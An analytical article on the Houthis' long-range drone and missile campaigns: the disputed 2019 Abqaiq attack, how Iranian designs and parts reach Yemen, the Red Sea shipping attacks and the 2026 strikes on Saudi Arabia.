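# Houthi drone and missile campaigns: long-range precision strike by a non-state group

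## The Houthis' weapons and the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants

The Houthis are an armed movement that governs Sanaa, Yemen's capital, and much of the country's north. They grew out of a religious revival among Zaydi Shia Muslims, whose heartland is the mountains near the Saudi border, and they have fought Yemeni governments since 2004. Very few states have ever recognised them as Yemen's government. Outside Yemen they are best known for long-range precision strikes, which until recently only states could carry out. In these strikes, each guided weapon is aimed at a particular building, machine or ship, sometimes from well over 1,000 km away.

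The Houthis' first missiles came from the Yemeni army. Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen's president until 2012, fought a series of wars against the Houthis but allied with them after an uprising forced him from office. When the Houthis entered Sanaa in September 2014, army units still loyal to Saleh helped them or stood aside. These units also handed over their depots and Soviet-designed Scud missiles, and brought crews who knew how to fire them. In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen to restore Saleh's successor, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, to power. When Saleh tried to change sides in December 2017, the Houthis killed him and kept most of the arsenal.

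"Non-state group" is therefore an awkward label. The Houthis fit its legal meaning, an armed organisation that is not a recognised government, even if it rules territory. But they run ministries and intelligence services, collect customs duties at the Red Sea ports of Hodeidah and Salif, and charge a second round of duties on goods that arrive by road. In November 2019 Iran's president formally received their ambassador. Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues, then the UN Panel of Experts that independently investigated breaches of the Yemen sanctions for the Security Council, describe these arrangements in *Rapport final du Groupe d'experts sur le Yémen* (2020).

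The Houthis use three types of long-range weapon. A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and explodes when it hits its target. A cruise missile is also powered for most of its flight and usually flies low, but it is several times faster than a drone. A ballistic missile fires a rocket motor at the start of its flight and then follows a high, mostly unpowered arc.

A weapon's guidance matters as much as its range. The simplest method is to load fixed coordinates before launch and let the weapon steer to them using satellite signals and inertial navigation, in which onboard sensors track every turn and acceleration. This works only against stationary targets. A remote operator can instead steer the weapon by watching video from its camera, as long as the radio link holds. A seeker, a sensor such as a radar or camera in the weapon's nose, guides it to the target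 in the last part of the flight, so the weapon can follow a moving ship. With autonomous target selection, software, rather than a person, selects and attacks a particular target after launch.

### The attack of 14 September 2019

By 2019, the Houthis had been firing at Saudi Arabia for years. The United Nations found Iranian-made components in the debris of five ballistic missiles fired from Yemen into the kingdom after July 2017, according to *UN report confirms debris from missiles that hit Saudis from Iran*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. In July 2018, Houthi attacks on tankers led Saudi Arabia to temporarily stop exporting oil through the Red Sea.

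From May 2019 the Houthis made greater use of longer-range drones and cruise missiles. On 14 May drones struck two pumping stations, at Afif and Dawadmi, on Saudi Arabia's east-west pipeline. Cruise missiles hit Abha airport, near the Yemeni border, in June and again in August, and a desalination plant at Shuqaiq in between. On 17 August the Houthis sent what they described as ten drones against the Shaybah oil field, near the border with the United Arab Emirates. Gunaratne and colleagues found little damage there but thought the range was notable, since Shaybah is more than 1,000 km from Houthi territory. None of the strikes in this period significantly reduced Saudi oil production, and Gunaratne and colleagues judged that their effect was mainly psychological.

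Abqaiq was a different kind of target, a plant that removes gas and sulphur compounds from the crude oil of many wells so that the oil can go on to tankers and refineries. Its owner, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, describes it as the largest plant of its kind in the world. It can handle about seven million barrels a day, roughly 7 per cent of world production. Khurais, an oil field further inland with its own processing towers, produces about 1.5 million more.

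The first weapons struck Khurais at 03:31 and Abqaiq at 03:41, and the attack was over by 03:50. Saudi Arabia counted 18 drones and 7 cruise missiles. The drones hit Abqaiq, four of the missiles hit Khurais, and the other three fell in the desert near Abqaiq. Satellite images from before and after the attack appear to show 19 impacts at Abqaiq: 14 on storage tanks, three on processing units and two that damaged nothing. The Panel, which visited a week later, counted at least 18 impacts there and noted how consistent their positions were from tank to tank. At Khurais, the missiles hit four of five towers at the same point on each. The Panel suspected that the attackers had launched more than 25 weapons, because two tanks and one tower were untouched in rows where everything else had been hit.

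Tanks and towers do not move, so accurate coordinates could in principle have been enough to hit them. The Panel thought the weapons were more accurate than any earlier Houthi weapons it had seen, but it did not establish how they were guided.

Aramco's output fell overnight by 5.7 million barrels a day, from 9.8 million to about 4.1 million, a loss of around 5 per cent of world supply. Oil prices jumped, then settled fairly quickly once the Saudis had promised to fill the gap from reserves and finish repairs by the end of the month.

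No air defence battery is known to have brought down any of the weapons. Abqaiq had short-range batteries nearby, which the Panel saw on its visit, and the kingdom also owned American Patriot systems. Patriot was designed mainly to stop high-flying aircraft and ballistic missiles, whereas drones and cruise missiles fly low, where ground radar picks them up late. Press reports also cited inattentive crews and batteries that faced Yemen and the Gulf while some of the weapons came from other directions. Surveillance cameras recorded guards firing machine guns at the drones. The Panel guessed that neither Aramco nor the government had seriously expected an air attack from Yemen at such a distance.

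### The Houthi claim

Within hours, Yahya Sare'e, the Houthi military spokesman, announced on television that his forces had attacked with ten drones, and thanked "honourable and freedom-seeking people" inside Saudi Arabia for their help. The Houthis presented the strike as retaliation for the coalition's war in Yemen. US officials disputed the claim the same day. On 18 September, Sare'e told reporters that the drones had left from three launch sites. He said some were improved versions of the Qasef and the Samad, which the Houthis were already known to use, and others were a new type that could drop four separately aimed bombs.

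The ten drones the Houthis first claimed to have used could not account for 18 impacts at one plant and four at another if each drone struck only once. United Nations officials who briefed the Security Council in December 2019 noted that both the number and the types of weapon failed to match the claim. A handful of the four-bomb drones Sare'e described could explain the number of impacts, but not the cruise missiles found in the desert. Sare'e mentioned this drone only after others had challenged the first account. He promised to show it "soon", but the Houthis had not released a picture of it by the time Gunaratne and colleagues finished their report at the end of the year.

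Because the Houthis gave a false account of the weapons, their claims about who launched what are weak evidence, and the question has to be settled by examining the wreckage. They may still have taken part in the attack, since a movement that had played a small role might well exaggerate it.

### The UN Panel's case

The Panel rejected the claim for three reasons: the weapons could not have flown far enough, they came from the north, and they were too sophisticated. All three reasons depend on evidence that the Saudis had handled first. By the time the investigators reached the plants, the Saudis had moved the debris to Riyadh. Gunaratne and colleagues also complain that, despite many requests during the year, Saudi Arabia did not let them inspect items such as flight recorders and guidance systems. The investigators could check some of the evidence themselves. Drone parts they saw in November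 had oil on them, as parts from inside a tank would. Small metal cubes lodged in the pipes at Khurais matched those in the warhead of an identical missile that the US Navy had seized from a boat in the Arabian Sea.

The Panel based its conclusion mainly on the weapons' range. It estimated how much fuel each weapon could hold, divided that by the rate at which the engine would burn it to get a flying time, and multiplied the flying time by a likely speed. It called the results "very rough". The drone, a delta-wing type that the Houthis had never displayed, had an estimated range of 540 to 630 km, or up to 900 km if it had a second fuel tank, which one government reported but the Panel never saw. The Quds-1 cruise missile had an estimated range of around 800 km. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst who reviewed the report for the Washington Institute in 2020, accepted the conclusion but disagreed with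 several of the numbers.

| Weapon and target | Estimated range | Distance from Houthi territory |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-wing drone, Abqaiq | 540–900 km (Panel); 180–300 km (Nadimi) | about 1,200 km (Panel); about 1,000 km (Nadimi) |
| Quds-1 cruise missile, Khurais | about 800 km (Panel); about 700 km (several governments) | about 1,000 km (Panel); about 900 km (Nadimi) |

Every combination of distance and range estimates leaves the weapons short of their targets, but by varying margins. The Panel wrote that the distances were "well beyond even the most optimistic range projections", which is true of its own distances. With Nadimi's distances and the Panel's highest ranges, each weapon falls short by only about 100 km, which is arguably within the error of so rough a calculation. The Panel may also have underestimated the missile's range, because it used the engine's fuel consumption at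 full thrust, and a missile that cruised at less than full thrust would stay in the air longer.

Nadimi's much lower estimate of the drone's range, 300 km, would rule out a launch from Yemen. It assumes an engine that burns about three times as much fuel as the Panel supposed. But the same type of drone struck the pumping stations in May, roughly 700 km north of the Yemeni border. Nadimi's estimate would mean that attack did not come from Yemen either, although the Houthis claimed it and the Panel listed it among their long-range strikes. Even by the Panel's estimate, the drone could fly that far only with the second fuel tank.

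The premise about range applies only to the delta-wing drone and the Quds-1 as they were in 2019, not to every Houthi weapon. The Samad-3 drone had already reached Shaybah, so range would have been a poor reason to doubt the Houthis if the wreckage at Abqaiq had come from Samads. In 2024, a Houthi drone reached Tel Aviv.

The direction of approach alone is weak evidence of where the weapons were launched, because attackers can route drones and cruise missiles to arrive from any side. The Panel worked out from the position of the holes that the drones had come into Abqaiq from the north or north-west and the missiles into Khurais from the north or north-east. Camera footage from Khurais supported the finding about the missiles.

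The direction of approach helps identify the launch site once it is combined with the drones' range, because a detour uses fuel. According to the United Nations briefing, the United States had learned from one drone's debris that it passed a point about 200 km north-west of Abqaiq shortly before the strike. Flying from Yemen by way of that point would add about 200 km to the direct route and increase the shortfall in range from 100 km to 300 km. That gap seems too large to be easily explained by errors in a rough estimate. However, the United States had already blamed Iran, and the Panel could not verify the position it reported.

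The same point raises a problem for Nadimi's account. He suggests that the drones could have taken off from an Iranian base across the Gulf, 306 km from Abqaiq, or from an Iranian island 230 km away. Either route is more than 400 km long if it passes through the American waypoint. That is beyond the range he gives for the drone, so either his figure is too low or the drones took off from somewhere else.

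The remaining issue is sophistication, which the Panel used in two senses, one of which concerns manufacture. The delta-wing drone was much better made than the Qasef and the Samad, which looked home-built, and the Panel did not believe that anyone in Yemen had developed or produced the Quds-1. The Panel may well be right, and Iranian designs and parts did reach Yemen. But a group can launch missiles it could not build, so where the weapons were made has almost no bearing on who fired them in September. The missiles that hit Abha airport were also Quds-1s, and Gunaratne and colleagues concluded that someone had supplied them to the Houthis in breach of the embargo.

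The other sense concerns skill. Launching 25 or more weapons so that they reach two sites undetected within twenty minutes takes planning and know-how that "the Houthi forces were not known to possess". This sense is more relevant, but the argument rests on an absence of evidence, and the Panel had no access to Houthi territory and got no reply to its letters. Crisis Group quotes a similar remark by the UN Secretary-General in December 2019, that the Houthis had neither shown nor been assessed to have the materiel used in the attack. That is fair for the drone, but for the missile it is hard to reconcile with the Panel's report, since Houthi media had displayed the Quds-1 that summer.

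Even if all three premises hold, they exclude only a launch from Houthi-held Yemen. The Panel recognised that Houthi teams might in theory have fired from inside Saudi Arabia, from a third country, or from a ship or aircraft. Sare'e's thanks to helpers in the kingdom hint at the first of these. The Panel dismissed all these possibilities in a single sentence as "highly unlikely", because the operation was so complex and the Houthis had no suitable ships or aircraft. That is a reasonable judgement of plausibility, but it is not based on measurements.

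Perhaps for this reason, the Panel stated its conclusion with two degrees of certainty. It wrote in the summary, which the United States Institute of Peace reprinted in *U.N. Report*, that the Houthis were "unlikely to be responsible", but at the end of the detailed study it wrote that they "did not launch the attacks". The evidence supports only the milder wording. The United Nations reissued the report in April 2020, but the correction notice to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020) lists no change to the study of the attack.

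### The attribution to Iran

The Panel monitored the Yemen sanctions, so it had to consider whether the Houthis had carried out the attack. It did not name another culprit, and nobody had asked it to.

Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, blamed Iran within hours of the attack and later called it an act of war. Unnamed American officials told reporters that they had identified a launch site in southern Iran and had seen preparations for drone flights there, but they did not publish the intelligence. On 18 September, Saudi Arabia's military spokesman displayed the debris, called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran" and ruled out Yemen as the launch site, but did not say where the weapons had been launched.

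France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed on 23 September. In their *Joint statement by the heads of state and government* (2019), they declared it clear "that Iran bears responsibility for this attack" and added that there was no other plausible explanation. Pompeo promptly thanked them for confirming Iran's "sole responsibility", which they had not done. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, pointed out the next day that they had chosen the words "bears responsibility" carefully. The lawyer Stefan Talmon argues in *The distinction in international law between "bearing responsibility" and "being responsible"* (2019) that a state can bear responsibility for an attack it did not carry out, by supplying weapons, money, training or political guidance. On that reading, the European statement, unlike the American one, is compatible with a Houthi launch of Iranian weapons.

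Iran denied involvement. Its foreign ministry ridiculed the "no other plausible explanation" argument and objected that the Europeans had blamed a third country while the Yemenis themselves were claiming the strike. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister, told reporters that the Houthis had every reason to retaliate and that it would be "stupid" of Iran to attack on the eve of its president's visit to the United Nations, TheJournal.ie reported. This argument from motive is weak, because the Houthis' readiness to claim the attack would have made it less risky for Iran to carry out.

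In a February 2020 statement, which Iran Watch reproduces as *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020), the US government said the Panel's finding supported its own position, "reinforcing the conclusion" that Iran was responsible. The finding gives that conclusion some support, because if the Houthis did not launch the weapons, Iran is the obvious suspect among the few that remain. But other suspects would have to be ruled out too, and a launch by an allied militia in Iraq, for instance, would also be consistent with an approach from the north.

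The strongest physical evidence came later and concerns a separate question, where the weapons were made. In December 2019 the UN Secretariat, which monitored a separate resolution on Iran, could not yet confirm their origin. By June 2020 it had concluded that the cruise missiles and delta-wing drones were of Iranian origin, as the Secretary-General reported in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020). His staff had traced a missile component of the same kind to a shipment that reached Iran in March 2018, and had matched engines and electronics to equipment that Iran had exhibited. According to Crisis Group, Zarif accused Washington of coercing the Secretariat into using "forged documents".

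The Secretariat's finding makes Iran's denial of any involvement very hard to believe, but it does not identify who launched the weapons. The finding also covers the missiles fired at Abha airport, which the Panel thought had come from Yemen. Iranian manufacture is consistent with Iran attacking Abqaiq itself or arming someone else to do it. The range estimates and the approach from the north count against a launch from Yemen, and together they make the Houthi claim improbable. The public evidence for a launch from Iranian soil is mostly statements by American officials.

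## How Iranian designs and parts became weapons assembled in Yemen

In 2019 the Houthis were firing Iranian-made cruise missiles at Abha airport. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80 per cent of the items seized on their way to the Houthis were materials for making arms, such as components, chemicals and machine tools, rather than complete weapons. The figure comes from a 2026 report on the Houthis' supply chain by the Century Foundation, an American research institute, whose researchers interviewed about 150 people and compiled a database of some 140 seizures.

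### From whole weapons to parts

Advisers from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran backs, were working with the Houthis from about 2006, but Yemen already had plenty of rifles, and the advisers supplied few weapons. In January 2013 US and Yemeni naval forces stopped a dhow, a traditional cargo boat, carrying rockets, portable anti-aircraft missiles and explosives. Its crew told UN investigators they had sailed it from Iran. The seizure and the crew's account are good evidence that this shipment came from Iran, but they don't show how many others got through.

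After the Houthis took Sanaa in 2014, Iranian aircraft and ships allegedly delivered arms openly until the Saudi-led coalition took control of Yemen's airspace and waters. Smuggling then became the main route. The Houthis had probably run out of captured army Scuds by mid-2017, and from about 2018 they relied on Iranian-designed missiles and drones for long-range strikes. Of the forty items from 2015 to 2018 in the Century Foundation's database, fifteen were Iranian, six Russian and two Chinese.

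Iran's deliveries of whole weapons and of kits overlapped. By 2015 the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, was already sending missile components for assembly in Yemen, according to The Iran Primer's *Houthi Explainer*. A missile in sections is easier to hide on a small boat than a whole one.

Local manufacture became visible in 2018, when Houthi media showed the movement's president touring workshops where Yemenis made moulds for drone bodies and assembled mortar shells and landmines. The propaganda footage is evidence that the workshops existed, but not of how much they produced. Wreckage is more informative. Around 2020, UN investigators and other experts noticed that some missiles, drones and mines were more crudely built than earlier Iranian ones, and concluded that they were assembled in Yemen. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation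 that examines weapons recovered in war zones, found in a 2020 study of Houthi drones that the Houthis could make some components themselves but bought the more sophisticated electronics abroad.

At that time components and raw materials accounted for about 35 per cent of recorded seizures, and most were for landmines. The later rise to over 80 per cent probably overstates the change. After air strikes damaged the port of Hodeidah, ships diverted to Aden, which the Yemeni government holds, and customs officers there opened containers that would otherwise have gone straight to the Houthis. In October 2025 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen attributed an increase in detections to these diversions. Some of the parts had presumably been arriving undetected for years.

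The containers at Aden also held computer-controlled lathes, welding robots and equipment for making circuit boards, which a group that only assembled kits would hardly need. Satellite measurements are consistent with local manufacturing. At six suspected sites in northern Yemen, night-time light began to increase in 2020 and grew fastest between 2023 and 2025. But the Century Foundation's researchers describe these only as likely production or storage sites, and storage could also explain the light.

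### How investigators establish origin

The simplest method is to compare debris with known models. *DIA's Seized At Sea* (2024), from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, compares photographs of parts seized in January 2024 with missiles that Iran had displayed and with debris from earlier Houthi attacks, and concludes that the similarities "strongly indicate" Iranian origin. A match identifies the design but cannot by itself rule out a copy made elsewhere. The method also requires a known original, and the Iran Primer lists Iranian equivalents for most Houthi missiles and for the Qasef drone, but none for the Samad. Arms experts consulted by the Century Foundation still believe the Samad is an Iranian design that the Houthis tried out before militias in Iraq received it.

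Investigators can also ask a manufacturer who first bought the part with a given serial number, then ask each buyer about the next until records are missing or someone won't cooperate. UN staff traced a cruise missile component to Iran this way after the Abqaiq attack. Even without a named buyer, parts from one production run can connect weapons found far apart. Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body for rebels* describes how an earlier investigation by Conflict Armament Research used a batch of gyroscopes to link a drone captured in northern Iraq, another that crashed near Aden's airport and an intercepted shipment of drone parts. Tracing sales fails when a part is counterfeit, because the company named on it has no record of the sale.

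*Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, a 2026 study by Conflict Armament Research, examines more than 800 missile and drone components from boats seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. Its main new evidence is the labels that the packers put on the parts. These labels can show who a shipment was for and how the recipients were meant to use it.

### The labelled kits

Much of the study concerns a single dhow. The National Resistance Forces, an armed faction allied with the Yemeni government, stopped it in June 2025 with about 750 tons of munitions and equipment on board. The Jerusalem Post reports that the investigators linked components from the cargo to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missile types. These included anti-ship, anti-aircraft and ballistic missiles, some of which the investigators had never before seen in Houthi possession.

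The missiles came in pieces, marked with codes that used Iran's names to show which missile each piece belonged to. Pieces of the anti-aircraft missile that the Houthis call the Saqr, for example, were marked 358, its Iranian name. The investigators think the codes were probably assembly instructions. Rob Hunter-Perkins, the organisation's head of research, calls the packages "DIY kits" and argues that they are harder to detect than whole missiles and take a lot of planning, according to AlTaher in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026).

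The labels are strong evidence that the packers worked with Iranian missile designs and expected the recipients to be able to assemble the missiles. Manufacturers had made some of the electronics within the previous two years, so the cargo was not old stock. The evidence calls for some caution because the Houthis' enemies seized the cargo and held it before outsiders examined it. But hundreds of consistently labelled parts would be difficult to fabricate, and US forces had found similar missile components on boats they boarded themselves in January 2024.

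Most of the parts inside the Iranian missiles were apparently made outside Iran. The investigators could link only 5 per cent of the components to Iranian production. The brands on the parts belonged to companies based in at least 16 countries and territories, including China, Germany, Japan, the United States and Iran itself. Many were multipurpose components, sold for civilian use but also usable in weapons. Iran's own missile industry depends on such parts, so the Houthis, who receive the missiles as kits, depend on them too.

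The 5 per cent is a minimum, because it includes only parts that the investigators could positively link to Iran. A part's brand shows where the company has its headquarters, which may not be where the part was made, and the investigators have found that some components in such weapons are counterfeit. The figure also doesn't measure Iran's overall contribution to a Houthi missile, because a simple count gives a microchip the same weight as a rocket motor and leaves out the design.

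### What the Houthis make themselves

In a report from around 2022, quoted by Trends MENA, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen found that the Houthis assembled most types of drone and short-range rocket in their own territory, using engines and electronics bought through intermediaries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. But the panel had not believed that anyone in Yemen produced the Quds-1 cruise missile. In January 2021 it wrote of growing evidence that "individuals or entities" in Iran were supplying significant volumes of weapons and components.

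By 2025 the Houthis were making more of their missiles, but the difference remained:

| Weapon | Work done in Yemen | Supplied from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Manufacture in very large numbers | Chemicals and detonators |
| Drones | Assembly of most types, manufacture of some parts | Designs, engines and electronics |
| Cruise and ballistic missiles | Bodies, fuel and explosives | Designs, guidance systems, motors and other critical parts |
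| Anti-aircraft missiles | Assembly | Designs and labelled kits |

The entry for missile motors is the least certain. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, yet the Century Foundation's researchers know of only five captured motors, all liquid-fuel and all from one shipment in January 2024. Nobody has intercepted a motor for the longer-range solid-fuel missiles, although these motors are large and heavy. Either they arrive by an undiscovered route or the Houthis make them. The researchers favour the first explanation because the motors are hard to manufacture. If they are wrong, local production is further along than the table suggests.

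The Houthis claim to be much more self-sufficient than this. In October 2025 their leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, declared Yemen "first among Arab states in war production", with products ranging from pistols to missiles. The claim to make their own weapons has some substance for landmines and many drones, but for more complex weapons it mostly describes final assembly. The Houthis said that domestically made systems had shot down at least seven American Reaper drones in early 2025, but FDD's Long War Journal (2025) points out that the dhow stopped that June was carrying Iranian anti-aircraft missiles. It was also carrying parts for a rifle that the Houthis claim to produce. In 2026, when Iran's port of Bandar Abbas was under bombardment, the Stimson Center judged that assembly in Yemen still needed imported components "at every level".

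Iran admits supporting the Houthis politically but denies helping them get arms. It has become very hard to sustain the explanation that private smugglers acted without the government, a possibility the UN Panel's phrase "individuals or entities" left open. US Central Command reported that a company affiliated with Iran's defence ministry had made many of the systems on the June 2025 dhow, and photographs of the cargo show manuals in Farsi, according to The Maritime Executive's *Massive Cache of Iranian Weapons Intercepted on Way to Houthis*. The dhow also carried an anti-drone interceptor that Iran had unveiled only months earlier, which private traders could hardly have obtained without help from officials. The public evidence contradicts a blanket denial, though it does not show who approved the shipment.

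### Training and the supply network

Assembling weapons from parts, and rebuilding a workshop after an air strike, takes trained people. Century Foundation researchers documented 30 to 40 Houthis training on drones and missiles in Syria in 2023, and more than 70 technicians at one session in Iraq in 2024. Instructors also travel to Yemen, though the number of foreign advisers there is uncertain. Yemeni politicians claim there are over 1,500, while a former senior American commander suggested "dozens". The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported in 2025, citing confidential sources, that Hezbollah specialists were still advising on missile and drone operations.

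A small group of Houthi, Quds Force and Hezbollah officials plans what to buy, what to make and whom to train. The group leaves purchasing and transport to businessmen, shipping agents and smugglers, some of whom do not know what they are carrying. The Century Foundation describes four supply channels. Dhows from Iran, the busiest channel, bring the most important items to Yemen's coast. Other goods come through Djibouti and Somalia, in commercial containers, mostly from China, or overland after landing in Oman or the United Arab Emirates. When pressure closes one channel, traffic on another increases.

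The UN Panel instead describes the land crossings as reportedly the main routes in use. The two accounts may partly overlap, since much of what dhows land on the eastern coast continues by truck. Oman denies that its border is porous and told the Panel that it uses fences, cameras, patrols and X-ray machines. Ship movements are also easy to misread. The Century Foundation's researchers studied suspicious transfers between ships off eastern Yemen for a long time before concluding that the transfers were part of a fuel-smuggling business unconnected to Houthi arms.

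### What the embargo, seizures and export controls stop

The Security Council imposed the arms embargo in April 2015 with no expiry date. The embargo closes the legal arms market to the Houthis, but governments have to enforce it. The UN experts who monitor it carried out their whole 2025 inquiry without an arms specialist, and 63 per cent of their letters were still unanswered when they finished. A separate UN mission inspects ships in Djibouti before they go on to Houthi ports, and in May 2025 it found hidden military equipment in two of four containers from China. The mission cannot stop a ship that refuses to call at Djibouti, and at least five large cargo ships sailed directly between Iran and Houthi ports between October 2023 and May 2024.

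Naval patrols deprive the Houthis of some weapons. The United States and its partners stopped at least 20 smuggling vessels between 2015 and 2024, according to the DIA. But the crew of a dhow seized in June 2025 reportedly admitted to twelve earlier trips in eighteen months, which would mean that patrols caught only one of the crew's thirteen voyages. Several European and American officers told the Century Foundation's researchers that their mandates in the Red Sea did not cover smuggling. Wider powers to search ships are controversial. China argued in the Security Council in November 2025 that interdictions would infringe the authority of states over ships flying their flags, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of 2140 Yemen Sanctions Regime for One Year* (2025).

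Export controls apply where goods leave the supplier's country, by requiring companies to get a licence before sending listed sensitive goods abroad. They do little about parts made in Iran, because the exporting state is the supplier, so other countries have to intercept those parts in transit. Controls can raise the price of specialised foreign components and slow their delivery, but they are weakest against widely sold goods. Small engines, satellite navigation receivers and carbon fibre have many makers and many innocent buyers, and a part may change hands several times before it reaches Yemen. A container that Yemeni officers opened in November 2024 held school supplies for about 50 companies, with undeclared devices that receive ships' identification signals among them. The man named as the recipient told investigators that his shipping office had not been able to check who sent the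 devices. A ban broad enough to cover all such goods would also restrict ordinary trade in one of the world's poorest countries.

In November 2025 the UN Security Council nevertheless asked its experts for advice on multipurpose components and chemicals. A year later it unanimously adopted a resolution that seeks to restrict the ones used in Houthi drones and missiles, without authorising force, as Hilotin reports in *UN Security Council renews sanctions on Yemen's Houthis*. The resolution also asks for the expert panel to grow from four members to six, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026). The Council has until January 2027 to specify how the controls on components will work, according to Libnanews' *Yémen : sanctions reconduites, embargo à renforcer* (2026).

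## Attacks on ships from 2023 and on Saudi Arabia in 2026

A truce in April 2022 halted the Houthis' attacks on Saudi Arabia. Their drone attacks had reached a record in 2021, according to *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies*, a study by ACLED, which counts violent incidents. By autumn 2023 they had fired more than 1,000 rockets and missiles at Yemeni and regional enemies and carried out more than 350 drone attacks, according to a conservative count in The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. Most of their targets had been on land, but in November 2023, soon after the war in Gaza began, they turned to merchant ships in the Red Sea.

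### Why ships are harder to hit

A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 km in an hour. A drone that takes an hour to reach the ship's last known position will arrive after it has left, and even a ballistic missile with a five-minute flight will land more than 2 km behind the ship. Fixed coordinates could have been enough at Abqaiq, but they are of little use against a moving target. The attacker needs a recent position, a forecast of where the ship will be, and a seeker or remote operator to correct the remaining error.

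Finding merchant ships is fairly easy, because most broadcast their identity, position and course by radio to avoid collisions. The Houthis could also use coastal radar and lookouts in small boats, and the United States accused an Iranian ship in the area of passing them information. A crew could switch off its broadcasts, but that made a collision more likely and did not hide the ship from radar.

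The Houthis were less good at working out whose ships they were attacking. They said they were targeting ships linked to Israel, and later to the United States and Britain, but some of the ships they attacked had only outdated links to those countries or none. In February 2024 they hit the Star Iris, which was carrying maize to Iran.

### The Red Sea campaign

The campaign began on 19 November 2023, when Houthi fighters landed by helicopter on a car carrier, the Galaxy Leader, and took its 25 crew members hostage. Within weeks, the Houthis were also attacking ships with drones and missiles, including anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had used in combat before.

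Counts of the attacks vary widely. The Century Foundation counts more than 115 "complex attacks" on merchant and naval ships between October 2023 and October 2025. The Pentagon said in March 2025, well before the end of that period, that the Houthis had attacked American warships 174 times and merchant ships 145 times. The difference presumably arises because a salvo of several weapons can count as one attack or as many. For the same reason, any overall hit rate would be unreliable. The sinkings and deaths are better documented:

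| Ship | Attacked | Main weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubymar | February 2024 | Ballistic missile | Sank, no deaths |
| True Confidence | March 2024 | Ballistic missile | Stayed afloat, three deaths |
| Tutor | June 2024 | Explosive drone boat | Sank, one death |
| Magic Seas | July 2025 | Gunmen in small boats, drone boats, missiles, explosive charges | Sank, no deaths |
| Eternity C | July 2025 | Gunmen in small boats, drone boats, missiles | Sank, at least four deaths |
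| Minervagracht | September 2025 | Cruise missile, by the Houthis' account | Stayed afloat, one death |

The Houthis sank four ships and killed at least nine sailors, but long-range precision weapons caused less of the worst damage than the campaign's reputation suggests. Aerial drones damaged several ships but sank none on their own. Three of the four sinkings involved drone boats, which strike near the waterline, and the two in July 2025 also involved armed men at close range.

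The Houthis sank only four ships and failed to hit most of those they aimed at, but their attacks still closed the Red Sea route to much of the world's trade. The Suez Canal Authority recorded 13,213 transits in 2024, half the 26,434 of the year before. Many ships went round southern Africa, which adds about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe. Insurers at times charged around 1 per cent of a ship's value for a single passage through the Red Sea, or $1 million for a ship worth $100 million. Shipping companies also had to consider the danger to their crews.

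### The naval defence and the American bombing

The United States organised a naval force to protect shipping in December 2023, and the European Union sent its own in February 2024. The warships shot down many of the drones and missiles, and none is known to have been hit. In January 2024, a cruise missile got within about a mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's last-resort gun destroyed it. By January 2025, according to the commander of the US Navy's surface forces, American ships had fired about 220 defensive missiles and 160 shells from their main guns. But escorts protect only the ships near them, and neither the Magic Seas nor the Eternity C had an escort.

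American and British aircraft began bombing Houthi launch sites and stores in January 2024, but the attacks on shipping continued. The United States bombed much more heavily from 15 March to 6 May 2025, striking over 1,000 targets by the Pentagon's count. In late April the American command said Houthi ballistic missile launches had fallen by 69 per cent and drone attacks by 55 per cent. Even if accurate, these figures would not show how much the bombing had destroyed, because the Houthis could have been hiding launchers and saving weapons. On 4 May a Houthi ballistic missile landed beside Israel's main airport.

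Two days later Oman announced a truce under which the Houthis and the United States would stop attacking each other. It did not cover Israel, and the Houthis did not treat it as covering other countries' merchant ships. In July they sank the Magic Seas and the Eternity C within a few days of each other. The bombing may have helped protect American ships, but it did not remove the Houthis' ability to attack others. The Stimson Center noted in spring 2026 that the Houthis had still not attacked an American ship. They paused the campaign only in October 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza.

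### The drone that hit Tel Aviv

None of the 46 drones and missiles that the Houthis are known to have fired at Israel in 2023 got through. On 19 July 2024, one drone got through and hit a block of flats in Tel Aviv, killing one man and injuring about ten other people.

Israel's military identified the drone as a Samad-3 modified for longer range, and said it flew about 2,600 km (1,600 miles) by a roundabout route and came in from the Mediterranean. In a straight line, Tel Aviv is roughly 1,900 km from Yemen's border. The Century Foundation says Houthi targets in Israel are 2,600 km from Yemen's borders, but that figure is the length of the roundabout route.

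The Israeli military said its operators had detected the drone but, through human error, had not treated it as a threat. The strike is good evidence of the drone's endurance but weaker evidence that the Houthis could get past Israel's defences at will, since it followed dozens of failed attempts.

### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Houthis waited until 28 March to fire a missile at Israel, which intercepted it. They fired more missiles and drones over the next ten days and claimed to have hit "sensitive" military sites, while Israel's military reported interceptions and one missile that fell in open ground.

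The Houthis struck Saudi Arabia in July 2026 after airstrikes linked to a dispute over an Iranian flight, according to Ynet's *Yemen's fragile ceasefire faces new test after Houthi strikes on Saudi Arabia* (2026). In early September they launched dozens of missiles and drones at Saudi energy sites and wounded at least 73 people, as Ben Ari reported in *Yemen truce unravels as Houthis attack Saudi Arabia and ground fighting intensifies* (2026). That month they also hit Riyadh, seized the rest of Yemen's Red Sea coast and blockaded Saudi oil exports, according to Al-Monitor's *Despite military might, Saudi struggles to crush the Houthis* (2026).

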